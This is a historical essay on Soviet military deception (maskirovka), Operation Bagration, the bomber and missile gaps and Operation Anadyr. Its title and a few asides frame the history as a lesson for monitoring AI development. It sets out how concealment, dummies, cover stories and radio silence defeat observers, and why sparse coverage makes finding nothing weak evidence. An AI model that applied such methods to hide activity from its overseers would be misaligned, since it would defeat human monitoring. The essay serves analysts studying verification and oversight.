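# Soviet maskirovka and Operation Anadyr: strategic deception against intelligence collection, and its relevance to monitoring AI development

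## Maskirovka: the Soviet doctrine of military deception

In the summer and autumn of 1962 the Soviet Union secretly shipped nuclear missiles and more than 40,000 troops to Cuba, while its diplomats assured Washington that the island was getting only defensive weapons. American intelligence had aircraft, ships, listening posts and refugees' reports, but no proof of a missile site until 14 October, when a U-2 high-altitude reconnaissance aircraft photographed one. The operation drew on a doctrine called maskirovka, which the Red Army had begun to write down in the 1920s and had used on an enormous scale against Germany. Monitors cannot see a rival's plans directly, so they infer them from photographs, intercepted messages, shipping records and what people tell them. Maskirovka is meant to make those inferences wrong, and monitors face much the same difficulty whether they are looking for a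 missile or a large AI training run.

*Maskirovka* literally means "a little masquerade", which Maier (2016) used as the title of a US Army monograph. The usual English translation, "camouflage", is too narrow. Russian has a separate word, *kamufliazh*, for the blotchy paint that breaks up a tank's outline. Armstrong (1988), in *Soviet Operational Deception*, lists the parts of maskirovka as camouflage, concealment, cover, misinformation, the guarding of plans, and deception proper.

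*Camouflage* (Matsulenko, Beketov and colleagues, 1989) is a detailed Soviet account of maskirovka, made up of two military studies from 1975 and 1976 that the US Air Force translated and published in one volume. It defines maskirovka as both hiding troops and installations from enemy reconnaissance and misleading the enemy about where forces are, how strong they are and what they intend to do. Concealment keeps true evidence from an observer, while deception gives him false evidence or arranges true evidence so that he draws a false conclusion. An army can be decent at one and very poor at the other, as the Red Army was in 1941.

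Maier also notes that US doctrine directs deception only at enemy forces and rules out misleading one's own troops or the public, while maskirovka has no such rule. Soviet and Russian planners decide whether to fool their own side by weighing the benefits and drawbacks, and Maier argues that this habit has since spread from the army to the whole Russian government.

### From a school magazine to the encyclopedias

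The origins of maskirovka are somewhat unclear. *Russian military deception*, a Fandom wiki article, describes a Russian army deception school that was active in 1904 and disbanded in 1929, but a wiki is thin support for the earlier date. The evidence for the early 1920s is stronger. *A Deception Primer for the Fledgling Red Army* (Glantz, 2016) describes "Red Deceiver", a magazine that the Higher Schools of Military Maskirovka published in February 1923. It contains drawings of a camouflaged gun and bridge from the previous autumn's manoeuvres, mock gun positions, a note on smoke, poems about imagination, and a comic piece about two soldiers, Trosha and Prosha, who spend an exercise fooling people. The cover slogan calls maskirovka both the shield and the sword of the Red Army. Glantz attributes this enthusiasm to weakness, since the new state had just fought a civil war with few resources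 and deception was inexpensive.

A 1924 directive for higher commands already contained most of what Soviet officers were still learning about deception fifty years later. According to Glantz's summary, quoted on Fandom, the directive said that deception should be based on activity, naturalness, diversity and continuity, and should consist of secrecy, imitation, demonstrative actions and disinformation. Glantz writes that by the mid-1930s, field regulations required every operational plan to include a maskirovka plan. The 1939 draft regulations required commanders of every rank to camouflage their units without waiting for instructions.

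The doctrine had an early success in August 1939 at Khalkhin Gol, on the Manchurian border. General Georgi Zhukov hid his preparations for an attack on Japanese forces there by moving troops at night and passing false information over radios and telephones. Armstrong reports that the Japanese command later admitted that no intelligence from any level had led it to expect an offensive on that scale.

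Germany's invasion in June 1941 took the Soviet Union by surprise. Stalin had received reports of the German preparations but, according to *Soviet Deception Operations during World War II* (Pirnie, 1985), took them for tricks by Western powers who wanted to drag him into the war. He had also purged the commanders who drafted the regulations of the 1930s. In September 1941 the chief of the General Staff complained in a directive that units seldom tried to mislead the enemy. They only hid, often badly. The few exceptions showed that deception could work. On 27 July German aircraft had bombed a false fuel depot near the town of Staraya Toropa and left the real depot close by untouched, though Matsulenko and colleagues concede that it was poorly camouflaged.

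Recovery took time. For an offensive in July 1942, two fronts (the Soviet equivalent of army groups) set up special staff sections and used four camouflage companies, three rifle companies, more than 800 mock-ups and false coded radio traffic to simulate a concentration of forces in the wrong place. Pirnie calls it the first planned maskirovka operation of the war, but the offensive still made only slow progress. New regulations in 1943 made maskirovka a command responsibility, and from the end of that year Soviet staffs planned it routinely for major operations. Glantz judges in *Soviet Military Deception in the Second World War* (1989) that the Soviets had mastered surprise at every level by the last two years of the war.

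After the war, the doctrine appeared in Soviet reference books. The *Soviet Military Encyclopedia*, as quoted by the military history blog Weapons and Warfare, ties maskirovka to surprise and extends it to the "routine activity of troops" as well as to combat, which makes the definition relevant to peacetime. Judging by a summary on the wiki Citizendium, the *Great Soviet Encyclopedia* entry mostly lists techniques, including nets, dummy tanks and ships, false command posts and naval bases, blackouts, fireworks to suggest life in an empty camp, recorded or muffled noise, and measures against radio interception.

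### Four methods and three levels

Concealment is the most familiar method. Pirnie writes that in 1943 Soviet engineers built twenty-two bridges across two Ukrainian rivers with the roadway 20 to 30 centimetres underwater, and used them in the counteroffensive towards Kharkov.

A dummy is a false object or site meant to be mistaken for a real one, and a decoy is a dummy meant to draw attention away from something real. Matsulenko and colleagues describe how a Major Gudimov's engineers built nine dummy anti-aircraft guns from tractor wheels and painted poles in the summer of 1943. The engineers placed them at the edge of a forest under deliberately sloppy camouflage. When a German reconnaissance aircraft appeared, they burned smoke powder to imitate firing. When the bombers followed, they lit packets of gunpowder and took cover. The Germans attacked the site six times in a day and dropped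 117 bombs on it.

Demonstrations use real troops carrying out real activities in a misleading place. *Deception in Soviet military doctrine and operations* (Hamilton, 1986) distinguishes the feint, which usually commits a small force to contact with the enemy, from the demonstration, which usually avoids contact. Soviet officers used the terms more loosely. The men who carry out a feint may think it is an ordinary combat mission.

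Disinformation is false or deliberately discredited information that reaches the opponent through people, the press or diplomats. Before the landing at Novorossiysk on the Black Sea in September 1943, Soviet staffs put out false orders describing it as a diversion for a main landing two days later and further west. When the troops came ashore, the Germans were still waiting for the main landing.

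Under Soviet manuals, every unit should conceal itself at all times without waiting for orders, but needs permission from higher command to use dummies or feints. This is because a convincing false target draws real enemy forces towards it, and they may attack a neighbouring unit whose commander did not know about the deception.

The doctrine also has three levels. At the tactical level, a division or smaller unit hides its preparations for a battle. At the operational level, an army or front disguises the place, time and scale of an offensive. At the strategic level, the Supreme High Command plans deception for whole campaigns. The upper levels depend on the lower ones. Armstrong stresses that operational deception works only if the troops keep strict tactical discipline. Even if a front has invented a tank army on paper, one lorry driver with his headlights on can reveal the real one.

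Armstrong's best operational example is the 3rd Guards Tank Army's move in late October 1943 from a bridgehead on the Dnieper south of Kiev to another north of the city. The army had to move more than 300 tanks and assault guns along 200 kilometres of road and across two rivers. It left wrecked and dummy tanks in its old positions, and its command posts there kept sending routine radio messages. German maps of 30 October still showed the army in the southern bridgehead, although it was already arriving in the north. German intelligence was about four days behind the army's movements, long enough for the attack from the north to come as a complete surprise.

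### Activity, plausibility, variety, continuity

The names of the four principles vary by translator. Keating's *Maskirovka* (1981), a US Army student paper based on Soviet writings, uses roughly the same names as this report, while the Air Force translators preferred "aggressiveness" and "persuasiveness" for the first two.

*Activity* means working persistently to shape the enemy's beliefs instead of hoping he looks elsewhere. The standard illustration is Senior Lieutenant Didenko's rifle company, which held a mountain pass in the Caucasus in September 1942. After beating off a German scouting party, Didenko expected a full attack in the morning. Overnight his men camouflaged their real positions and dug false trenches and gun pits nearby. Nine bombers hit the false strongpoint at dawn. A battalion of motorised infantry then came down to the river with bridging equipment, confident that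 no defenders were left, and came under fire from the company.

*Plausibility* means the false picture has to fit what the enemy already expects to see. In another story, a rifle platoon of a few dozen men had captured a village overlooked by a German observation post. The platoon commander sent soldiers out of the village under cover of bushes and had them walk back along a ravine in full view, repeatedly, all afternoon. The Germans counted about 200 men. When the platoon attacked at dusk, the Germans withdrew in a hurry. The principle also explains Major Gudimov's sloppy camouflage. Real guns are normally camouflaged, so a dummy has to be camouflaged too, but not so well that the enemy misses it.

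*Variety* means avoiding predictable habits, which the Red Army often failed to do. According to some German accounts, German troops arriving in a new sector would look over the ground, guess from experience where the Soviet command post was, and in many cases find it there.

*Continuity* requires deception to start early and never lapse. The 5th Tank Army's night crossing of the Don before the Stalingrad offensive of November 1942 succeeded except for one tank corps, which German aircraft caught in daylight. The lapse in Cuba was much worse. After hiding the missiles during the voyage, the Soviets built launch sites in plain view from the air.

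The stories about Didenko and the platoon are teaching material. They all end well, and the enemy always behaves in a way that supports the lesson. They are good evidence of what Soviet officers learned, but weak evidence of how often deception worked.

### What an observer can see, and how to spoil it

Soviet officers closely studied how their opponents collected intelligence, since these were the methods they had to defeat. The 1976 manual in the Air Force volume describes NATO's methods in turn. Observers on the ground use optics, night-vision devices and radar. Aircraft add photography, which the manual rates as the most important form of air reconnaissance. It calculates that an ordinary aerial photograph shows objects 20 to 40 centimetres across, and a detailed one shows objects of 3 centimetres. Side-looking radar works at night and through cloud, out to 80 kilometres from a high-flying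 aircraft, but does not detect vehicles inside a forest. Infrared sensors detect warm engines and even people, though not in rain, and close analysis of the film takes six to eight hours. Listening posts intercept radio traffic and take bearings on the transmitters. Agents and raiding parties observe in person. Open records are also a source of intelligence, as Soviet staffs clearly recognised, since they had the army newspapers print articles about defence before major offensives.

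Each of these methods has a gap that a commander can use to hide if he knows which method he faces. Hiding is much harder when one aircraft carries several kinds of sensor. Repeated photography also makes it harder, because an analyst who compares two pictures of the same field can look for changes and does not have to recognise anything at first sight.

Reconnaissance of every kind detects signatures, the observable features by which an activity can be recognised. Soviet manuals call these features "telltale signs" and list them: the shape and shadow of equipment, the number of vehicles and the distances between them, tracks, engine noise, heat, and the pattern of radio traffic. A 1944 booklet for soldiers explains that small details give away an artillery position, such as the outline of the gun shields, the shine of metal, and the path worn by the crew's boots. It advises gunners to repaint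 the shields, avoid laying out the position in a neat circle, and extend the path past the guns so that it does not end at them.

Builders of dummy positions can use the same list. If the enemy identifies a battery by its worn paths and muzzle flashes, a false battery needs paths and flashes, but its guns can be poles.

Deception can hide an object, disguise its purpose, or invent an object that doesn't exist, and each method leads the observer to a different mistake. When an object is hidden, as the underwater bridges were, the observer counts too few. The second method uses a cover story, an innocent explanation for activity that cannot be hidden, so the observer sees the activity but mistakes its purpose. Before the Stalingrad offensive, camouflage companies at Uryupinsk made an ammunition dump look like a Russian farm village. In May 1944, the command of one front ordered officers who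 were scouting ground for an attack to pose as inspectors of the defences and carry matching certificates. When an object is invented, the observer counts too many. Five of the twenty-two bridges that one front built over the Don in 1942 were fakes meant to draw German fire.

Hiding, dummies and disguises also call for different remedies. A better camera or another flight helps a lot against hiding, and a closer look will often expose a dummy. Neither helps much against a good disguise, because the observer can already see the object but mistakes it for something else. To detect the disguise, the observer needs somebody on the inside or a second source whose information doesn't fit the cover story.

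Hamilton adds that a lie deceives only if the target believes it. In war, deception helps the deceiver only if the target then acts on the false belief, or fails to act because of it. The deceiver's records are therefore weak evidence of whether a deception worked unless the target's records are also available.

### Operation Bagration, summer 1944

Operation Bagration was the Soviet offensive of June 1944 against Army Group Centre, the German forces holding Belorussia. It was the main effort of a summer campaign that ran from Finland to the Balkans, and the Soviet General Staff wanted the Germans to expect it elsewhere.

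On 3 May it ordered the Third Ukrainian Front, far to the south near the Moldavian border, to simulate a concentration of eight or nine rifle divisions with tanks and artillery. Men, vehicles and some real guns had to move about in the area. Real anti-aircraft guns had to stand among the dummy tanks, with fighters patrolling overhead, as they would over a real force. The front had to photograph the result from the air to check that it was convincing. The display was to run from 5 to 15 June. The Third Baltic Front received similar instructions in the north. Three real tank armies also assembled opposite Lvov in the western Ukraine. They drew German attention before Bagration and attacked once it was under way.

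In Belorussia the Soviet command did the opposite and hid its preparations. Only a few men at the top knew the whole plan, and in each front two or three staff officers worked out their part and reported it to the commander in person. A directive of 29 May restricted movement to the night, except for small groups in weather too bad for flying. Newly arrived units kept radio silence, and their pilots were not allowed to fly reconnaissance over German territory. Troops had no contact with civilians. Anti-aircraft batteries were not allowed to open mass fire on a single German reconnaissance aircraft, since a heavy barrage would have revealed that there was something underneath. The command banned transmission on front and army radio networks, except for the air force, air defence, reconnaissance battalions and artillery fire control. Soldiers in the sectors chosen for the assault built field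 fortifications and false minefields, as if they expected to stay put. Marshal Rokossovsky, who commanded the First Belorussian Front, recalled trains carrying mock-up tanks and guns away from the front by day, while the real units moved up at night.

Maskirovka did not always fully succeed. When the 5th Guards Tank Army left Ukraine for Belorussia, the front it was leaving built five false tank areas, twelve false artillery areas, seventeen false fuel dumps and twelve false ammunition stores. Radio operators followed a script that the tank army's staff had left, which included a few messages in deliberately weak code. Pirnie reports that the Germans were not entirely deceived, apparently because agents had told them about the mock-ups.

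Other parts worked well. The 6th Guards Army moved along the front to a position northwest of Vitebsk, and the German corps opposite detected no part of it until 22 June, the day before the main attack there, when the corps identified only one division.

The German estimate came from Foreign Armies East, the intelligence branch of the army high command that covered the Soviet Union. In early May it predicted offensives towards the Baltic and into the Balkans, with the Balkans more likely, and relative quiet opposite Army Group Centre. By 12 May it had added a secondary attack towards Lvov. On 20 May Hitler moved the LVI Panzer Corps, Army Group Centre's only mobile reserve, south to the army group holding the northern Ukraine. Three armies inside Army Group Centre then reported preparations for an attack on their own sectors, correctly located in several cases. In June Foreign Armies East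 dismissed the activity as an apparent deception. The high command continued to expect the main attack in the south until 20 June.

The Soviets opened with reconnaissance attacks on 22 June and staggered the full assaults over the next two days to make them look like isolated actions. The German high command did not grasp that the target was Minsk until 28 June. Pirnie puts the German loss at about twenty-five divisions, some 350,000 men.

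Maskirovka probably does not explain all of this. The false divisions in the south were due to appear on 5 June, but the German estimate dates from early May and the panzer corps left on 20 May. The dummies therefore cannot have caused the German belief, though they may well have helped to sustain it. The concealment in Belorussia and the real tank armies near Lvov probably had more influence.

The balance of forces mattered at least as much. Automatic Ballpoint's *The Mask of the Bear* (2010), a history blog, gives the Soviet strength as over 2.3 million men. For comparison, the destroyed German divisions, which were only part of Army Group Centre, had 350,000. Two of the attacking fronts received seven additional armies between them. With a correct forecast, the Germans would have kept the panzer corps in place and perhaps got more men out in time, but they probably would not have stopped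 the offensive.

German intelligence collection was also weak by then. According to Pirnie, it depended mainly on intercepted radio, aerial photographs, and agents in territory the Germans had once occupied. Soviet radio silence cut off much of the radio intelligence. Aerial photography was difficult because the German air force was heavily outnumbered in the east and the Soviets moved at night and hid under trees by day. Matsulenko and colleagues add that the Germans barely scouted the marshes south of Bobruisk because they did not believe a large force could attack through them, as one then did. Because the Germans had so few sources left, the Soviets could deal with each one separately, hiding real units from it and showing it false ones.

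Even so, the German armies at the front got most of the locations and the general timing right, but their superiors discounted the reports. Hitler was inclined to optimism, and his staff had spent three years expecting the Soviet Union to run out of men, so they found a huge build-up in Belorussia hard to believe. The Soviets were also known to fake concentrations, which must have made it easier for Foreign Armies East to dismiss a real one, much as Stalin had dismissed the warnings of 1941. Pirnie declines to say how far deception helped in the final battles of 1945, because the Germans were going to lose whatever they decided. The same caution applies in part to the summer of 1944.

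## Soviet exaggeration of bomber and missile strength, 1955–1961

From 1955 Moscow stood to gain if Washington overestimated its strength, because it had few aircraft, and later few missiles, that could reach the United States. In the summer of 1944, by contrast, Soviet staffs had wanted the Germans to undercount their troops in Belorussia. In *Strategic Power and Soviet Foreign Policy* (1965), Horelick and Rush treat the exaggeration as an attempt to deceive the West. There is little direct evidence of Soviet intent, however. Mihalka points out in *Soviet Strategic Deception, 1955-1981* that historians have to infer it by comparing what Soviet leaders claimed with the forces they actually had.

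The American records are fuller because the CIA has declassified many National Intelligence Estimates from the period. The CIA drafted these formal forecasts, and the State Department and the armed services endorsed them or disputed them in footnotes.

### The flypast and the bomber gap

The Bison was a four-engine Soviet jet bomber that American analysts compared with the B-52. According to a familiar story, the Soviet air force had only about ten Bisons at the Aviation Day display outside Moscow in July 1955, and flew them past the stand repeatedly so that foreigners would count more. Accounts differ on the details. *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, a CIA essay on Soviet strategy in the 1950s, says ten Bisons passed in different formations and looked like at least 20, which implied a fleet of up to 40. The blog Arms Control Wonk (2012) says ten Bisons and Bears (a turboprop bomber) passed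 six times.

American reports from the time do not support this. An observer saw three Bisons over Moscow on 6 April, practising for the May Day parade, according to the CIA's *Current Intelligence Bulletin* (1955). By 27 April observers had seen as many as ten in formation, according to a National Security Council briefing (*NSC Briefing*, 1955, National Security Archive). Rain cancelled the May Day flight, but photographs of the rehearsals had already shown at least 13, according to the CIA briefing *May Day Fly-By Rained Out* (1955). At the July display the Americans counted 12 Bisons and 7 Bears, no more of the new types than they had seen in rehearsal, according to the CIA's bulletin of 4 July.

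The pilots may still have circled back for a second pass, but if so, it did not raise the official count. *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* takes its account from a later history, and also places Bisons at the May Day air display that rain had cancelled. American observers were fairly attentive, at least by May Day 1957. They counted ten Bisons and nine Bears that day and noted which Bisons carried probes, according to *Soviet May Day Air Demonstration* (1957), also in the National Security Archive.

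The display still misled the Americans, who took the bombers over Moscow for the first output of a production line already well under way. Those aircraft were probably most or all of the Bisons in existence. In Soviet doctrine, this was a demonstration rather than a dummy, because everything the observers saw was real.

The alarm also began before July. Officials told the National Security Council in April that the Soviet bomber programme was well ahead of their estimate, which had predicted only 50 jet heavy bombers in service by mid-1957. On 18 May Brigadier-General Woodbury Burgess, an Air Force intelligence officer, said in a speech that the Soviet air force was as good as the American one and possibly better. His own chief of staff replied that he had exaggerated, according to *Soviet Air Power*, a newspaper report in the Papers Past archive. By then, Senator Stuart Symington was calling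 for a Senate investigation.

In 1954 the US intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviet Union would have about 100 jet heavy bombers by mid-1959. In NIE 11-56, issued in March 1956, they forecast 400 Bisons and 300 Bears for the same date. The Soviet Union built fewer than 100 Bisons in all and kept about 100 Bears in its long-range bomber force. Garthoff, in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, puts the Soviet peak at 150 heavy bombers, plus 50 fitted out as tankers, which is much closer to the 1954 forecast than to the 1956 one.

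NIE 11-56 stated that there was not enough intelligence to estimate the planned size of the Soviet bomber force with confidence, so it relied partly on what Soviet leaders would think they needed. On this reasoning, Moscow would put substantial effort into long-range bombers because it would want to be able to destroy American nuclear forces and would have to rely mainly on aircraft until 1959. The estimate also warned that the Soviets might concentrate on missiles instead, which is roughly what happened.

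U-2 aircraft flew over the Soviet Union five times in June and July 1956. The CIA's *The End of the Bomber Gap* credits their photographs with disproving an Air Force claim that almost 100 Bisons already existed. Forecasts of future bomber numbers took longer to fall because they depended on how many aircraft the factories could build. According to Garthoff, CIA analysts used the U-2 flights and other technical intelligence to study the aircraft plants, and had deflated the bomber gap by 1958.

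### Khrushchev's missile claims

By then Washington was worrying about intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). The Soviet news agency announced a successful ICBM test in August 1957, and the Soviet Union launched the first two Sputnik satellites that autumn. These achievements were genuine, but the Soviet Union exaggerated its missile numbers. On 5 February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, declared that "we have organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles". Parkinson and Potter, in *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history, report that two of the agency's missile specialists accepted mass production as fact in a paper that June.

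Soviet test launches suggested a slower missile build-up than Moscow claimed. An expert panel under Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft had expected 20 to 30 launches between November 1958 and July 1959, but when it met again in August 1959, the Soviets had made only 15. The panel concluded that the programme was moving at a deliberate pace, but still thought the Soviets could have 400 to 500 operational missiles by late 1962.

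The table shows how many ICBM launchers American estimators expected the Soviet Union to have, or believed it had, in mid-1961. The September figures in the first two columns are for strength at the time of writing. The numbers come from the estimates, as reported in Garthoff, Parkinson and Potter, and a CIA memorandum, *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961).

| Estimate issued | CIA or majority | Army and Navy | Air Force |
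|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | up to 500 | – | – |
| February 1960 | 140–200 | low end of that range | 185 |
| August 1960 | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | "a few" | at least 120 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | 10–25 | about 50 |

American analysts later put the true number at four.

### Why the bluff lasted

Khrushchev could maintain his claim because nobody outside the Soviet Union could check it. The obvious check was to find the launch sites, but U-2 flights had not photographed large areas of the country. In February 1960 Roland Inlow, the head of the CIA's guided missiles branch, reported that nobody had identified any operational sites. By April an interagency group had examined about 95 suspected locations. It confirmed only the test range at Tyuratam and rated four others as possible.

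The more of the country the Americans had seen, the more their failure to find launch complexes counted against Khrushchev's claim. Suppose ten complexes were scattered at random over the likely areas. An observer who had photographed a tenth of those areas would have about a one in three chance of missing all ten. If he had photographed half, the chance would be about one in a thousand. Finding nothing is therefore weak evidence when coverage is poor, and a cautious observer will assume there are missiles in the places he has not seen. The same arithmetic would apply to a monitor who could inspect only a few of a rival's data centres.

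Inlow and his colleagues used information from American missile contractors to work out what a Soviet force of 500 missiles would require. Inlow estimated up to 500,000 construction workers and numerous factories, and nobody had found signs of an effort on that scale. This was a better argument than the missing launch pads because, as Parkinson and Potter write, gaps in U-2 coverage could explain the missing sites but not the absence of a huge construction effort. The Air Force concluded instead that American collection was failing to pick up a large programme, but by that reasoning a lack of evidence could never lead an analyst to lower his estimate.

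On 1 May 1960 the Soviets shot down Francis Gary Powers's U-2, which was due to photograph Tyuratam and suspected missile complexes at Plesetsk and Yur'ya. U-2 flights over the Soviet Union stopped. The next missile estimate, in August, had 36 dissenting footnotes.

### Corona and the estimate of September 1961

The Corona satellite programme produced its first usable photographs of the Soviet Union that month. They were less sharp than the U-2's but covered a much larger area. The next mission, launched on 10 December 1960, photographed an ICBM site. The pictures improved over the following year, and analysts also learned that launch sites in the field closely resembled those at the test ranges, so they knew what to look for.

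*Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, the estimate of 21 September 1961 later published by the State Department, claims good coverage of more than half the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be. Analysts had found five confirmed or possible complexes. Two of them, at Yoshkar-Ola and Kostroma, were in places nobody had suspected, while many of the suspected places had none. More flights over only the suspected places would have ruled some of them out but would not have found the two new complexes.

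Other sources helped explain why there were so few missiles. In October 1960 a new type of ICBM exploded at Tyuratam, killing or injuring hundreds of people. Moscow Radio announced that Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the commander of the Strategic Rocket Forces, had died in an air crash. American analysts noticed that an unusual number of aircraft had flown to Tyuratam and that testing had stopped for three months, and neither fact fitted the cover story. Launches in February and March 1961 confirmed that a new missile was under test. The Soviets had evidently decided to deploy only a handful of their first ICBM, the SS-6, which was bulky and could not be kept fuelled for long.

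Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence who was spying for the CIA and the British, gave them the most direct account. In the spring of 1961 he told them that the missile gap was a hoax and that Khrushchev mainly wanted to give the impression of a big programme. Parkinson and Potter judge that his word alone would not have settled the matter.

The September estimate put Soviet strength at 10 to 25 ICBM launchers and forecast 75 to 125 for mid-1963. The Air Force dissented and forecast about 250. The later American count for mid-1963 was 91. The estimate also confirmed that the Soviets had a large force of shorter-range missiles, with about 250 to 300 launchers, most of them within range of Europe.

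### Soviet deception and American error

Soviet secrecy was essential to the overestimate, and the boasting probably mattered less. The highest forecast for mid-1961 dates from December 1957, over a year before Khrushchev claimed mass production, and the main estimates came down after his claim. He had also boasted earlier, so the timing does not rule out some effect. His claims got the attention of the White House and Congress, and for a time they misled CIA specialists. But the estimators produced most of the overestimate themselves, because they did not know the true number and thought it safer to guess high.

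Garthoff explains that intelligence officers believed an underestimate could bring disaster, while an overestimate would only mean spending more on defense than necessary. Lowering an estimate was also politically awkward. When Defense Secretary Thomas Gates told Congress in January 1960 that there was no missile gap, he explained that the agencies now estimated what the Soviets intended to build rather than what they could build. A week later, senators led by Lyndon Johnson questioned CIA director Allen Dulles about the change with open suspicion.

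Soviet deception cannot explain why the services disagreed so widely, because their analysts all faced the same secrecy and heard the same speeches. In August 1960 the Army and Navy forecast 200 Soviet ICBMs for mid-1963, while the Air Force forecast 700. Parkinson and Potter say that the footnotes served each service's short-term interests. The Air Force had a reason to see many Soviet bombers and missiles because it wanted more of its own, while the Army and Navy had a reason to see few because they were competing with it for money. The Army and Navy may therefore have come closest partly by luck. The Air Force also kept some of its evidence to itself, and the interagency committee had to formally request its list of suspected sites.

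Analysts also made an honest mistake about the SS-6. They saw repeated tests and assumed that the Soviets would deploy it widely. Parkinson and Potter call this the major flaw in the estimate of February 1960, though they add that continued testing was the strongest evidence anyone had. The SS-6 was a poor weapon, but it was a good rocket and went on to launch Soviet spacecraft for years.

### Why Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba

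Four days after the September estimate, the columnist Joseph Alsop exposed the bluff by publishing the estimate's main finding in the *Washington Post*. In October the deputy defense secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, said publicly that even after a Soviet surprise attack, the United States could hit back at least as hard as the Soviets had struck.

Some historians think Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962 mainly because of this exposed inferiority, a view Graham Allison argued for in *Essence of Decision* (1971). According to the September estimate, Moscow had hundreds of launchers for missiles that could not reach the United States from Soviet territory, and very few for missiles that could. The shorter-range missiles could reach American cities from Cuba, so Khrushchev would not have to wait for his new ICBMs.

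The other main explanation is the defence of Cuba. In April 1961 the CIA landed a force of Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Fidel Castro. After the invasion failed, the United States turned to sabotage. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that he wanted above all to prevent another invasion. John Lewis Gaddis largely accepts this in *We Now Know* (1997), a history of the early Cold War that draws on newly opened communist archives.

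Critics of this view object that protecting Cuba did not require missiles that could hit Washington, and that a Soviet garrison with short-range weapons might have been enough. Its defenders can answer that only a threat to the United States itself would deter an invasion, because Moscow had no hope of winning a conventional war far from home and close to Florida. Khrushchev himself cited both motives, adding in the same memoirs that the missiles would have evened up the balance of power.

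## Operation Anadyr: secrecy, cover stories and false assurances

After trying for five years to convince Washington that he had missiles he did not have, Khrushchev needed to hide real ones in 1962, at least until they were ready to fire. Defence minister Rodion Malinovsky and Matvei Zakharov, who headed the General Staff during the operation, presented the plan to him on 24 May in *Memorandum from Malinovsky and Zakharov on deployment of Soviet Forces to Cuba* (1962). They proposed a force drawn from every branch of the services, including a missile division of five regiments. Three regiments would bring 24 launchers for the R-12 (NATO's SS-4), which had a range of roughly 2,000 kilometres, and the other two would have the longer-range R-14 (SS-5). The Presidium, the Communist Party's top committee, approved the deployment the same day, according to RussianSpaceWeb, a website on Soviet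 rocketry.

Khrushchev did not need to keep the secret indefinitely, because he planned to visit Cuba in November and reveal a defence treaty with Castro. Under the schedule in force that autumn, the R-12 regiments would be ready by 1 November and the last R-14s by New Year.

*Soviet Deception in the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hansen, 2002) describes the secrecy measures in detail. James Hansen, who had worked for the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency, relies heavily on the memoirs of General Anatoli Gribkov, one of the Soviet planners. In May 2022 the Russian defence ministry declassified more than 30 of the original documents, according to the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute. The documents support much of Gribkov's account and correct it in places.

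### The planners

On 26 May 1962, two days after the proposal, *List of the Generals and Admirals involved in Work on Operation "Anadyr"* (Ivanov and Ivanov, 1962) named 51 people from the armed forces and two from the merchant fleet ministry. Thirteen of them worked on the whole operation, and the other 40 dealt only with their own part of it, such as signals, finance or fuel. Gribkov's best-known claim is that the General Staff gave the planning to only five officers (four generals and a colonel) and widened the circle over the summer. Five may well be the right number for those who drafted the plan, but the list shows that the circle was wider almost from the start. A deployment on this scale needed the navy, the railways and the paymasters within days.

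The drafters did not use typists. A colonel with good handwriting copied out the proposal, and the full plan was still handwritten when Malinovsky approved it on 4 July and Khrushchev on 7 July. Some supporting papers were typed, however. A supply order that Malinovsky and Ivanov (1962) issued in June ends with the name of its typist, Gukina.

These precautions were aimed at spies inside the Moscow ministries, and they seem to have worked. Hansen describes no leak from the General Staff, and the ships first made the Americans suspicious.

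The ban on messages was aimed at eavesdroppers, above all the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Soviet orders still required some reports in cipher, so Hansen goes too far in writing that between May and October nobody sent a message about the deployment, even in code, and that senior officials carried everything by hand. In *Instructions for the Operations Group in the Port Unloading the Troops*, which deals with the Soviet loading ports despite its title, Zakharov (1962) told the officer in charge at each port to report in cipher by eight every morning and to keep a telephone line manned day and night. In *Instructions for the Chief of the Advance Survey Group and His Deputies*, Zakharov (1962) required the officers scouting Cuba to send two cipher reports, one by 15 July and one by 30 July.

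An order to send a report does not prove that anyone sent it, but Major General Igor Statsenko, who commanded the missile division, also mentions cipher in his post-mortem, the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Report of the Commander of the 51st Missile Division* (1962). He gave most instructions in person or through liaison officers. His headquarters received more than 800 papers a month at home, but only ten in all during the busiest period in Cuba. The Soviets had cut their traffic so far that the NSA had hardly anything to work on except the ships' radios.

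### The Arctic story

Anadyr is the name of a river that flows into the Bering Sea and of a bomber base in the same region. The General Staff chose the name to suggest an exercise in the far north. Officers told the troops only that they were going somewhere cold. They told missile engineers, who needed more detail, that they would be taking intercontinental missiles to Novaya Zemlya, an Arctic island where the Soviet Union tested nuclear weapons. Many units received skis, felt boots and fleece-lined parkas.

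This story was aimed at Soviet soldiers. Clark (2021) explains that the planners deceived their own troops, and even senior commanders, because foreign intelligence might recruit them or overhear them. Soldiers who believed they were going to the Arctic would also sincerely repeat the story to a spy.

The Arctic cover story certainly worked on the troops. One general who had already reached Cuba asked Gribkov why his men had winter clothing. Gribkov told him to "think like an adult", since tropical kit would have revealed the destination. Hansen gives no example of a Western agent who reported the Arctic story, so its effect on foreign intelligence is unknown.

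Secrecy also had drawbacks. The Wilson Center describes troops who arrived badly prepared for the tropics and reported blown fuses, corrosion and generator failures. Statsenko complained that nobody had allowed for the heavy rains of September and October. Nor had anyone checked Cuba's electricity supply, which ran at 60 hertz and was useless for Soviet equipment. Some of this was ordinary carelessness, but secrecy probably made it worse, because only a handful of people were allowed to know that the destination was Cuba, and so very few could ask what a missile regiment would need there.

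### The agricultural specialists

The first delegation landed in Havana on 29 May. Officially, it was a group of farming experts led by Sharaf Rashidov, a senior party official from Uzbekistan, but the member called "Engineer Petrov" was Marshal Sergei Biryuzov, the commander of the Soviet missile forces. The ambassador privately told Raúl Castro, the Cuban defence minister, who Petrov was, and three hours later Biryuzov was in Fidel Castro's office.

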